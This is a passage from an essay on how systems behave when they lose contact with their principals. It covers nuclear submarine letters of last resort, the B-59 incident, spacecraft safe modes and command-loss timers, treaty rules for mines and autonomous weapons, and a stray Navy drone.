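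Secrecy therefore lets a prime minister forbid retaliation without weakening the deterrent, and some might well want to. The American Prospect (2008), summarising *The Human Button*, reports that Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. He had to hide this during exercises to keep his job. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said that he would have retaliated if he had felt it necessary. Healey never wrote a letter, so Callaghan's remark is the better guide to what one might have contained. Destroying old letters also protects the uncertainty. If historians could read the last ten and found that eight forbade retaliation, r would fall for every future prime minister.

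The drawback is that nobody can find a mistake in the letter before a commander has to act on it. An order to retaliate may not specify whom to strike, since a prime minister writing in peacetime can't know who will attack. The War Zone asks how a commander would find out. The submarine carries information for striking a wide range of countries, so a short order could leave him to choose among them. The Cabinet Office briefing may steer prime ministers towards clear wording, but no officer reads the letter beforehand to check whether he could carry it out.

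A prime minister who writes a letter telling the commander to use his own judgement leaves him the decision the letter was supposed to settle. This is an extreme case of the choice between rules and discretion. After several days of listening, the commander might know who had attacked and whether the fighting had stopped, which the prime minister could not have known when writing the letter. But the commander would be deciding the fate of millions of people without advisers and without having been elected.

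A commander ordered to join an ally would take his orders from a foreign government. UK Defence Journal reports that after a nuclear agreement with France in July 2025, defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the prime minister alone still controlled the use of British weapons. A prime minister who chose this option would be using that control to transfer it to the ally's government. The commander would also have to make sure that whoever answered him really spoke for that government.

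Acton heard senior naval figures suggest that a commander might follow his own judgement even if the letter told him to fire. No penalty would deter him, because there might be no court left to impose one. As one commenter on Naval Gazing argues, the letters can work only if crews obey lawful orders even when they could get away with disobeying them.

### The Soviet submarine B-59

In October 1962 a Soviet crew had to decide what silence meant under much worse conditions. Four diesel submarines left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy didn't know about. The National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull.

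By late October the United States was blockading Cuba. Its navy planned to signal submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges, and the State Department sent the procedure to Moscow. The Soviet commanders later said they never received it, but Peace News, a campaign magazine, says the procedure did reach B-59. Even a crew that knew the signal might have misread it. The American captain John Peterson acknowledged that the charges could have sounded very different from below.

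American ships surrounded B-59 on 27 October. The fullest account of the next few hours comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes flat batteries, temperatures of 45–50°C and officers fainting in the foul air. The charges exploded right beside the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff in Moscow. According to Orlov, Savitsky ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there". He then consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface.

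Other crew members put the most dangerous moment after that, on the surface at night. In the version told by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, American aircraft flew low over B-59 with searchlights and fired their cannon nearby (National Security Archive, 2022). Savitsky thought he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared, but a signals officer with his equipment was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. In this version the order never reached the torpedo officer.

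The two accounts may describe separate episodes. Peace News, citing the historian Serhii Plokhy, says that two of the submarine's officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, remembered one order given under water and another on the surface. But none of the men who described the exchange on the tower had witnessed it, and Ketov was not on board. Arkhipov, who was there, avoided the question of nuclear use in his only known public talk on the subject, in 1997, and didn't mention his own part. He said that a captain might have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft was firing at the submarine or around it.

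It is also unclear who had to agree to a launch. In the usual account, Savitsky needed the consent of all three senior officers, and Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats this account but calls the details controversial. If so, the launch rules provided a safeguard, but it may instead have been luck that a calm officer of Arkhipov's standing was on that submarine. The instructions were oral, so there is no written record to settle the point. If they allowed firing only when the hull was holed, as reported, Savitsky had no authority to fire, because the hull was intact.

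The audit on return also failed, because the report the commanders drafted for a debriefing in Moscow left out the B-59 incident completely. The National Security Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote the report. The public first learned of the incident in 1995, from a Russian newspaper. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that poor communications and failing equipment may have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once during the crisis.

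A British commander would have better air and more time than the commander of B-59 had, as well as a written procedure. But the procedure seems to assume several fairly quiet days to listen, which the commander might not get if enemy ships were hunting the submarine. By Ketov's account, the danger on B-59 passed because Arkhipov could see a signal lamp, and a submarine that stays hidden and silent can't get that kind of help.

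### How much the letters matter

Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters are much less important than their fame suggests. British intelligence judged in the 1960s that an attack without warning was unlikely. The Soviet Union would have had to prepare for war without anyone noticing and then destroy every Western capital and headquarters at once. In a slow-building crisis, one nuclear deputy would have gone to Whitehall and a second to the naval headquarters at Northwood, outside London. Ministers could also have sent small groups, each able to act as a government, into the countryside, and the letters mattered only if all these arrangements failed.

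Thin Pinstriped Line itself accepts the reply that an enemy looks for the case nobody has prepared for. The 1983 brief warned that if Britain made no provision for a surprise attack and the Russians found out, the deterrent would not be "credible in all circumstances". On this view, a letter can help deter an attack even if nobody ever opens it. But the enemy has to know or suspect that the letter exists, so its fame since 2008 is useful.

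The argument also depends on how many other links still work. On 4 September 2026, a tethered balloon broke up over Yorkshire during a test. It carried a 1,500-metre aerial for sending orders to submarines after a nuclear attack, and Byline Times calls it Britain's only emergency link of this kind. The ministry would not say whether weather or sabotage was the cause. An unnamed source told Byline Times that the balloon would be needed only if everything else had failed. Until Britain replaces it, a surviving minister has one fewer way to reach the submarine before its commander opens the safe.

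## Deep-space probes: what a spacecraft does when Earth falls silent

Distance alone puts a deep-space probe out of contact. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, and well over an hour to reach Saturn. In November 2026 Voyager 1, launched in 1977, became the first spacecraft to get a full light-day from Earth. An engineer who sends it a command now waits two days for the reply, as *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explains.

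Some faults develop faster than a signal can reach Earth. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, gives an example from Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017. If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft repressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could become catastrophic before the first sign of trouble reached Earth.

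Other silences are known years in advance. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction, and disrupts radio signals. Controllers stop sending commands to Mars for about two weeks because a garbled command could do more harm than none, and the spacecraft there follow commands loaded beforehand. Maintenance on Earth can cause much longer gaps. Only one dish, near Canberra, is powerful enough to command the two Voyagers, and NASA planned to take it offline for most of the period from May 2025 to February 2026.

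A probe is also often unattended. Morgan's earlier *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* calls constant monitoring from Earth impractical because antenna time and round-the-clock staff cost too much. Cassini's controllers loaded its routine commands in blocks that each covered eight to ten weeks.

Unlike a naval captain, a probe gains nothing by breaking its rules, so penalties serve no purpose. The danger is that a rule may be missing from its memory, corrupted, or wrong for the situation.

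### Monitors, responses and safe mode

Engineers call a spacecraft's defences against its own breakdowns *fault protection*. The first layer is a set of monitors that each compare a measurement, such as a temperature or a voltage, with a preset limit. Many monitors act only after several bad readings in a row, so that a passing glitch doesn't set off a response. Cassini, for example, had 192 electronic switches that cosmic rays occasionally tripped, and engineers wrote a monitor for them after launch. It checked one switch per second and acted after finding the same switch tripped three times in a row, so it took about six to ten minutes to respond.

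The second layer consists of preprogrammed responses. If one subsystem can fix a problem without affecting the others, its own software does so. Otherwise the main computer runs a response for the whole spacecraft. A general power failure would shut down the main computer too, so the power system itself detects the drop, cuts off everything nonessential and restarts the computer.

*Safe mode* is the general-purpose response to problems that the spacecraft can't solve alone. It cancels the current sequence of commands, turns off inessential equipment, turns the spacecraft to keep its temperature safe, and sets up a slow radio link. Then the spacecraft waits for engineers to work out what happened. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the laboratory's usual practice, ranks the safety of the hardware first, the ability to receive commands second and the ability to transmit third. Receiving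 presumably ranks above transmitting because engineers may be able to repair a spacecraft that can't reply, but can do nothing for one that can't receive.

Under the guide, a spacecraft should have a safe state that lasts at least two weeks. A fault response should be put on board only if controllers on Earth could not practically handle the fault, or if the fault needs a response within those two weeks. Two weeks allow 112 exchanges between engineers and the spacecraft at Cassini's distance, where a round trip takes about three hours, but only seven at Voyager 1's distance.

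Two weeks in safe mode can harm the mission even if the spacecraft stays safe. Among Saturn's moons, Cassini had to correct its course three times per orbit, and a long stop could have taken it off its planned route. Its safe-mode link carried only 5 bits per second, so a million-bit file would take more than two days. Engineers therefore added a response that switched to the main antenna an hour after safe mode began and raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second, which cut the time for the same file to about nine minutes.

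By 2011 Cassini had entered safe mode six times. Morgan attributes two of these to operator error and two to cosmic rays. The other two came from a misaligned star sensor and an oversensitive software setting. None came from a worn-out part, although the system is mainly meant to protect against failed hardware.

A spacecraft also has to keep evidence for an audit once contact resumes. JPL's guide requires it to record data before, during and after any fault response, log when each monitor and response was active, and prevent the response from overwriting the record. These records are for diagnosis and don't need to be secure against a machine that would falsify them. The guide also says that fault protection need not guard against sabotage or operators' mistakes, which simplifies the design but leaves a large gap in protection.

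### The command-loss timer

Safe mode is of little use if the spacecraft can't receive commands. Many probes therefore carry a *command-loss timer*. Cassini's counted down from a preset value of several days, and each command from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the software responded as if something had broken and kept changing the radio equipment until a command got through.

The cause might be a dead receiver, an antenna pointing the wrong way or a fault at a ground station. The timer triggers the same response in each case, but at worst a healthy spacecraft loses some days of science and switches to backup equipment unnecessarily.

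Suppose that engineers set the timer to five days, that a signal takes 90 minutes each way, and that Cassini's receiver fails on a Monday just after noon. With the pauses that Morgan describes, taking six hours for those that ran from five to seven, events might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | The last command arrives and resets the timer to five days. The receiver then fails. |
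| Saturday 12:00 | The timer reaches zero. The spacecraft changes to a backup oscillator, enters safe mode and points its main antenna at the Sun. A 15-hour pause begins. |
| Saturday 15:30 | A new command from Earth arrives, but the receiver is still dead. |
| Sunday 03:00 | The spacecraft swaps in backup radio equipment, including the spare receiver. A six-hour pause begins. |
| Sunday 04:30 | Controllers see the change, if the transmitter works. |
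| Sunday 06:30 | A command that they sent at 05:00 gets through. The timer resets and the search ends. |
| Sunday 08:00 | Confirmation reaches Earth. |

Pointing at the Sun also points the antenna roughly at Earth, since Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun as seen from Saturn. Each pause lasts at least two round-trip signal times, so controllers have time to notice the new arrangement and try it.

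If the swap on Sunday had not worked, the spacecraft would have gone on to swap other radio units and antennas. The whole series took about 5 days and 20 hours, enough time for roughly 20 more steps after the first pause. In this example it would end at 08:00 the following Friday, almost 11 days after the last command. Cassini would then switch to its backup computer and start again.

JPL normally makes a fault response shut itself off after its last step, so that a false alarm can't keep it running forever. The command-loss response is the exception and keeps trying to restore contact, because stopping would make the loss permanent. It starts when a time limit runs out, whereas a time limit on an AI agent usually just ends the run.

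The length of the timer is a compromise. If it is too long, a spacecraft with a broken receiver does nothing about it for weeks, but if it is shorter than a planned silence, the spacecraft starts swapping out healthy equipment. A five-day timer would have run out repeatedly during the work on the Canberra dish. JPL's guide calls for engineers to be able to change such settings from Earth, but they must then remember to do so before the silence starts.

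### When stopping would lose the mission

For most of a flight, a spacecraft can stop what it is doing with little harm, but not during orbit insertion. When Cassini arrived at Saturn in July 2004, it had to fire its main engine to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If the engine had stopped too early, the spacecraft would have flown past. During such critical events, JPL reverses its usual priorities and puts finishing the event on time ahead of the spacecraft's safety.

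The reasoning is simple to write down. Let p be the added chance of losing the mission if the spacecraft carries on despite an alarm, V the value of the mission, and D the cost of stopping. Carrying on is better if:

p × V < D

During an ordinary week, D might be 1% of V, so a 2% risk of losing the mission is a good reason to stop. During orbit insertion, stopping may lose the whole mission, in which case D equals V and the spacecraft should carry on if it has any chance of success. But a spacecraft that misses the planet can sometimes try again. Japan's Akatsuki failed to enter orbit around Venus in 2010 and succeeded five years later. If a second attempt preserves half the mission's value, D is only half of V, and the spacecraft should stop once p exceeds 50%.

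A spacecraft can respond to a fault and still carry on with a critical sequence. According to Morgan, a critical sequence that conflicts with a fault response waits for the response to finish and then restarts automatically, while an ordinary sequence stays cancelled until engineers restart it. Engineers can also turn off selected monitors in advance so that a false alarm doesn't interrupt a critical event, but they have to be confident that missing a real alarm wouldn't be worse than the interruption.

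Stopping can also do harm by leaving a job half finished. Mars Observer went silent on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, while its transmitter was off. In the most probable explanation, summarised in Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, a fuel line burst and the leak set the spacecraft spinning. The spin triggered a safe mode called contingency mode, which halted the stored commands, including one to turn the transmitter back on. The spacecraft might have been lost anyway, and the investigators listed three other possible causes. But with the transmitter on, engineers would at least have had a chance to find out what was wrong.

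### Three faulty commands

On 21 July 2023 controllers sent Voyager 2 planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, so the spacecraft could no longer receive commands or send data home. Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointed at Earth, and NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) gave the next reset as 15 October. Controllers could therefore have done nothing and expected contact to resume after 86 days.

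Controllers tried a quicker fix, using the Canberra dish to send a very strong signal, which NASA called a "shout", telling Voyager 2 to turn its antenna back toward Earth. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* warned beforehand that this might not work, but controllers could risk it because they had the October reset as a fallback. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and controllers waited 37 hours to learn the result. Data began to flow again on 4 August.

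Viking Lander 1 had a fallback too, but it didn't save the lander. It had been on Mars since 1976, and by 1982 its batteries were failing. On 19 November engineers sent new instructions for charging them, and the lander never transmitted again. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that the instructions had gone into the part of the lander's memory that controlled where its main antenna pointed. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna.

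Engineers calculated where the antenna was probably pointing and tried for months to get a command through. At first they loaded commands by hand, which took about two minutes each. Their later plan required at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, so JPL first had to write new software. They gave up in March 1983. Since nobody could inspect the lander, overwritten memory is the engineers' best explanation for the silence. They also considered that low battery voltage might have switched off its computer.

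Engineers had set up the fallback in January 1982 in case the last receiver failed. If the lander received no command from Earth over eight consecutive scheduled transmissions, a span of 56 to 64 days, it would start transmitting at regular intervals on its own. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) says that engineers would listen for the first of these transmissions on 5 May. No signal came. The program could work without a receiver, but it needed a working computer and an antenna pointed at Earth. Voyager 2's reset, by contrast, was designed to correct the antenna's pointing, which the faulty command had disturbed.

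Mars Global Surveyor fared worse, because its safe state helped to destroy it. The orbiter's two control systems were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005 operators updated the direction the main antenna should point in an emergency, but they entered the number with slightly different precision in the two systems. The difference was harmless, but when the team tried to correct it in June 2006, they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the mistake removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction.

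Five months passed without trouble before a routine command on 2 November drove one of the panels against its mechanical stop. The software treated the panel as stuck and put the orbiter into contingency mode, turning it so that one battery faced the Sun. When that battery overheated, the power software treated the heat as overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the full load alone, and both were probably flat within 12 hours. Controllers could not see the problem because the corrupted setting had turned the antenna away from Earth.

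Each response made sense for the fault it was designed to handle. A stuck panel is a good reason to stop and turn to a position that still gives power, and an overcharged battery does need to stop charging. But Mars Global Surveyor had neither fault. A bad setting had put it in a state its designers hadn't foreseen, and a default action is safe only in the states that its designers foresaw. JPL's guide says that entering a fault response by mistake must not endanger a spacecraft, but Mars Global Surveyor lost power within hours of doing so.

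The error also went unnoticed because it was in an antenna setting that the orbiter used only in emergencies. A mistake in an everyday setting would probably have shown up the next day. NASA's board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. It said that periodic reviews should have checked the settings. The board also noted cuts in staff and budget as the mission grew older, but found no direct evidence that they caused the loss. Viking's team had also faced heavy staff cuts and worked with obsolete equipment in that mission's last years.

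The audit that explained the loss relied mainly on records kept on Earth. An engineer at Lockheed Martin, which operated the spacecraft, traced the first alarm to the commands sent in June, a cause that the orbiter's last data did not show. A principal that keeps an exact copy of everything it has told a system can sometimes reconstruct a failure even if the system never makes contact again.

Testing can reveal some unforeseen problems in time to fix them. In February 2000 engineers sent Cassini a simulated signal from Huygens, the probe it would later release at Saturn's moon Titan. The test showed that Cassini's receiver could not properly decode data from a probe moving at the expected relative speed. The engineers had almost five years to solve this, and they changed Cassini's route to reduce the difference in speed. A safe mode is harder to rehearse, because the test interrupts the mission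 and carries its own risk.

### MAVEN and Voyager 1

NASA's most recent loss at Mars is MAVEN, an orbiter that had studied the planet's atmosphere since 2014. On 6 December 2025 it made a routine pass behind Mars, and controllers received no signal when it should have reappeared. Williams (2026), in *NASA Bids Farewell to MAVEN Mars Mission in Public Teleconference*, reports that the agency spent months trying to restore contact before announcing on 3 June 2026 that the mission was over.

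Investigators learned what they know from a fragment of data in ground antenna recordings. It showed MAVEN in safe mode and spinning at about 2.7 revolutions per minute, although it was not designed to spin in normal operation. According to *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*, the orbiter had been working normally in the preceding weeks, and the rotation probably drained its batteries over several hours. Commands to reboot its computers had no effect. NASA had not established the root cause by June, and the review board's final report was due later in the year. It would therefore be too early to blame safe mode for MAVEN's loss, although one can blame it for Mars Global Surveyor's. But safe mode could not keep MAVEN operating without power, and controllers had hours to act instead of the two weeks that JPL normally aims for.

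Voyager 1 has been luckier so far. In October 2024 it switched off one of its transmitters, apparently because its fault protection was responding to a problem, and NASA regained contact that month. It fell silent again on 18 October 2026. Controllers received no signal at two scheduled contacts a day apart, but the signal returned on 20 October before they had sent any commands to fix the problem. JPL found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backups had come on automatically. Engineers had not yet established why contact was lost. Waiting a day did little harm, because at that distance a reply to any command would have taken at least 48 hours to arrive.

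A second problem followed within a month. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the team learned on 14 November that Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data. It was still transmitting a plain carrier signal, which shows that the radio works but contains no information about the fault. Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026) notes that a similar fault in November 2023 took engineers until June 2024 to fix. The new fault was still unresolved at the end of November 2026.

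### Duties to other people and other worlds

A probe's operators also have obligations to people outside the mission. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. The usual concern is that microbes from Earth could survive on a spacecraft, reach a place where life might exist, and confuse the search for that life or harm it. Measures against this are called *planetary protection*. International radio rules also require operators to be able to turn off a spacecraft's transmitter by command, so that it can't interfere indefinitely with other users of the same frequencies.

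Both duties continue after operators lose control of the spacecraft. A spacecraft that has run out of fuel can still crash into a moon, and one that no longer receives commands can still transmit. NASA lost contact with its IMAGE satellite in 2005, and an amateur astronomer found it transmitting in 2018.

The safest course is to carry out the duty while the spacecraft still responds to commands. In the summer of 1980, Viking Orbiter 1 was about to run out of the gas that kept its antenna facing Earth and its solar panels facing the Sun. On 7 August a station in Spain commanded it to turn off its transmitters, and Mudgway reports that later searches confirmed they had stayed off. In JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded*, project manager Kermit Watkins explained that the power would have failed anyway, but that by sending a command "we will be sure that the spacecraft has been shut down".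 The team left the orbiter on a path that would keep it off the Martian surface until well after 2000.

Viking Lander 1's fallback conflicted with the radio rule. The lander was to start transmitting when it could no longer receive commands, so nobody could have told it to stop. NASA's own directive required a transmitter that could be switched off by command, so the project had to ask for a waiver. It argued that the lander would keep to its approved channel and that an onboard program would shut the transmitter down in 1996. If the program failed, the lander's nuclear power source should by then be too weak to run the transmitter. NASA approved the waiver in January 1982, in effect accepting a fixed shutdown date instead of shutdown by command.

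NASA deliberately destroyed Galileo and Cassini to keep them from hitting moons that might support life. Galileo, which orbited Jupiter, was nearly out of fuel and might have hit Europa, which probably has an ocean under its ice. On 21 September 2003, controllers sent it into Jupiter's atmosphere, where it burned up. Cassini was also running low on fuel and might have hit Enceladus or Titan. On 22 April 2017, it used Titan's gravity to move onto a path that would end inside Saturn on 15 September. From then on, it would have hit Saturn even if controllers had lost contact. They used the remaining five months to study the gap between Saturn and its rings, a region too risky to enter earlier in the mission.

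Operators who dispose of a spacecraft early give up the science it would still have done, but if they wait, they may lose control of it first. If the chance of losing control is 1% a month, delaying disposal by a year gives an 11% chance that it never happens. Cassini's operators avoided much of this dilemma by choosing a path that fulfilled their disposal duty without further commands and still left months for science.

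MAVEN's operators lost control of the spacecraft before they could choose how its mission would end. PetaPixel's *Mars Probe Declared Dead by NASA* (2026) reports that the spacecraft should stay in orbit for another 50 to 100 years and then crash into Mars. The usual standard for Mars orbiters limits the chance of a crash during the first 50 years after launch. MAVEN launched in 2013, so that period ends in 2063, before the earliest estimated crash.

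## Mines, missiles and drones: weapons that must stand down when control is lost

A probe's safe mode can be designed to keep the probe alive and get a signal through, because a probe that loses contact mostly endangers itself. A weapon out of contact endangers other people, so the usual remedy is to make it harmless. Governments wrote this remedy into a treaty on naval mines as early as 1907.

### The one-hour mine

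A naval contact mine is out of contact as soon as a ship lays it. It explodes against any hull that strikes it, no matter who owns the ship or whether the war is over. Many mines drifted away during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and China's delegates later told a peace conference at The Hague that such mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII. Article 1, in the text published by the State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

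A weapon can meet these rules without receiving any message. In a common design for anchored mines, the pull of the mooring cable held a switch closed. If the cable broke, a spring opened the switch and cut the firing circuit. A torpedo could have a valve that flooded and sank it at the end of its run. Such mechanisms had to work after months in salt water, where rust could jam a spring.

A mine on a two-knot current drifts two nautical miles in an hour, but one that stayed live for a month could drift 1,440. Navies gave up little by accepting the one-hour limit, because a ship would mainly drop loose mines to stop a pursuer, and an hour is enough for that. Anchored minefields were much more useful to them, and the convention let an anchored mine stay live for as long as its cable held. The parties promised to do their utmost to make these mines harmless within a limited time but never specified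 how long. A state whose mines did not meet the standard only had to convert them as soon as possible, and nobody had the right to inspect another navy's stock.

The convention's most important gap in the world wars was that it applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it. Russia is not among the signatories listed in the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) and never joined later, so the convention did not strictly bind Britain or Germany in a war that included Russia. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907.

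Navies went on to use mines in large numbers. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 moored mines between Scotland and Norway. In 1939 Germany began laying magnetic mines, which lie on the seabed and explode when a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around them. The convention covers only contact mines, so it would not have applied to magnetic mines even if it had been in force between the two sides.

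According to the same article, Convention VIII did have some influence on customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice. In 1946, British destroyers struck moored mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice noted that the convention was a wartime treaty, but still held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

### A limit with numbers

The 1907 text set no acceptable failure rate, so a navy could claim to comply with a mechanism that worked only half the time. For land mines, governments filled this gap in 1996 with *Amended Protocol II* to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which obliges its parties to meet the figures in a technical annex. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), states that mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missile must be able both to destroy and to deactivate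 themselves. These mines are especially dangerous because nobody sees exactly where each one lands.

The annex requires at least 90% of activated anti-personnel mines delivered this way to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, for instance by letting an essential battery run flat. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work after 120 days. This is a very strict form of expiry because nobody can extend the time a mine stays active, whereas a principal can usually renew a software agent's expiring permissions.

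Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines over a valley and all of them activate. Every one may be live until day 30. Up to 1,000 may remain after that, and up to ten may still explode when stepped on after day 120. If the self-destruct mechanism leaves the full 1,000, the backup has to disable 99% of them by day 120.

These mechanisms greatly reduce the danger, which can be measured in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine in the ground for one day. If the mines only just meet the limits, the valley has 300,000 mine-days in the first 30 days and at most 90,000 in the next 90. Even if the last ten mines stay live until ten years have passed, the total is about 425,000. The same number of mines without these mechanisms, all live for ten years, would total 36.5 million.

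Most of the remaining danger falls in the first month, when the standard gives people in the valley no protection. The standard also leaves the land difficult to clear. A disabled mine still contains explosive and looks the same as a live one, so a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 remaining mines as live to find the ten that are. Any mines that never activated add to that total, because the limits don't count them. The 1997 Ottawa treaty avoids these problems by banning anti-personnel mines altogether, but only for the states that have joined it.

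An army can check a batch of mines before using it by activating a random sample on a closed range. If 10% of the batch were faulty, the chance that n mines in a row would all destroy themselves on time is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 29. A test of 29 mines without a failure therefore gives 95% confidence that the batch meets the 30-day limit. The 120-day limit is much harder to confirm, because by the same reasoning 2,995 mines would have to be tested without one still working at the end.

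A cheaper test is to switch off the self-destruct mechanism in 299 mines and see whether the backup disables them all. If it does, testers can be 95% confident that the backup fails at most 1% of the time. If the self-destruct mechanism fails at most 10% of the time, both should then fail in no more than one mine in 1,000. This calculation holds only if the two mechanisms fail independently, the same condition that applied to a submarine commander's radio checks. Severe cold, for example, might stop a mine's clock and also slow the draining of its battery. The sample should therefore include mines that have spent years in storage, and testers should fire them from a gun into mud or snow instead of placing them by hand. The protocol gives no outside body a right to observe the tests, so other states largely have to trust the owner's results.

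### Directive 3000.09

A missile or armed drone often has a link to an operator, and its owner must decide what it may do if the link fails. The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which excludes mines. It distinguishes a *semi-autonomous* weapon, meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, from an *autonomous* one, which can select and engage targets by itself once somebody activates it.

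The first version, from November 2012, listed communications degradation among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. It also required that, if the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform degraded or failed, the weapon not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still finish an attack that the operator had chosen.

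The clause did not cover fully autonomous weapons. They are designed to choose targets without an operator, so the same rule would have made them useless whenever the link failed. The Pentagon instead relied on senior officials to review most of these weapons before it developed or used them.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version and dropped its lost-communications clause, although Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive did not radically change the policy. The nearest equivalent requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and an area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions, along with other relevant limits. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator, so it must stop if its link is dead. An autonomous weapon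 that is still within its limits, however, is apparently allowed to continue without a link.

The old restriction partly survives in the definitions. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, so it would not count as semi-autonomous. It would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

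The directive's definitions also specify what counts as a selected target. If an operator selects a particular column of six tanks and the link then fails, a semi-autonomous drone may keep attacking those six. It may not attack a seventh tank of the same model on another road, because a type of tank does not count as a selected target. The same standard applies to a "fire and forget" missile, which has no link after launch. To meet it, the crew has to fire the missile so that, as far as possible, only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on.

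The rules are less clear for autonomous weapons that have a human supervisor. The directive exempts some of these from senior review, including systems that defend a base against a sudden mass of incoming missiles, even if the weapon is away from the base and connected by a network. By definition, the operator must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and jamming and degraded communications both count as causes of failure. Read literally, this definition seems to require the weapon to stop by itself when the network goes down, since the operator could no longer stop it. But the directive never states that rule, and stopping the weapon during an attack could leave the base exposed.

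The 2023 version may not last much longer. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* gives a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules in December 2026. A rewrite could well be looser. Arms Control Today also describes an order requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

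### The helicopter that did not turn back

A spacecraft in safe mode can drift while it waits for help, but an aircraft has to keep flying or land. Unmanned aircraft therefore carry a *lost-link routine*, a preloaded rule for what to do without an operator. Typically, if the regular signal from the ground station stops for a set time, the aircraft flies to a planned point and circles there while it tries to reconnect. If it can't, it flies home and lands.

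On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter nearly 24 feet long, at its Patuxent River base in Maryland. The ground operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, according to FlightGlobal. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* cites a Navy officer who told The New York Times that a program should then have brought the helicopter straight back to the airfield. The helicopter instead flew about 23 miles the wrong way and entered the outer ring of restricted airspace around Washington.

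A Navy spokesman told CBS News that the unmanned helicopter was about 40 miles from Washington. At 90 miles an hour, it could have reached the city in less than half an hour. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station and landed it at a nearby Navy field. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* mentions no conflicts with manned aircraft.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action contributed. The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts and developed a software change, according to GCAC News' *Drone entered restricted DC airspace* (2010), a local blog that summarises newspaper reports. None of these accounts describes the faulty code or the change, so it isn't clear whether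 the routine failed to start or started and then steered the helicopter the wrong way. The accounts also differ on what the routine was, with Flying reporting that the helicopter should simply have landed.

A mistake in a lost-link routine, like the one in Mars Global Surveyor's emergency setting, can stay hidden through many normal flights. A navy can rehearse such a failure much more cheaply than NASA can, by deliberately cutting the link over an empty range. The second ground station was also valuable because it let the operators intervene when the default action failed.

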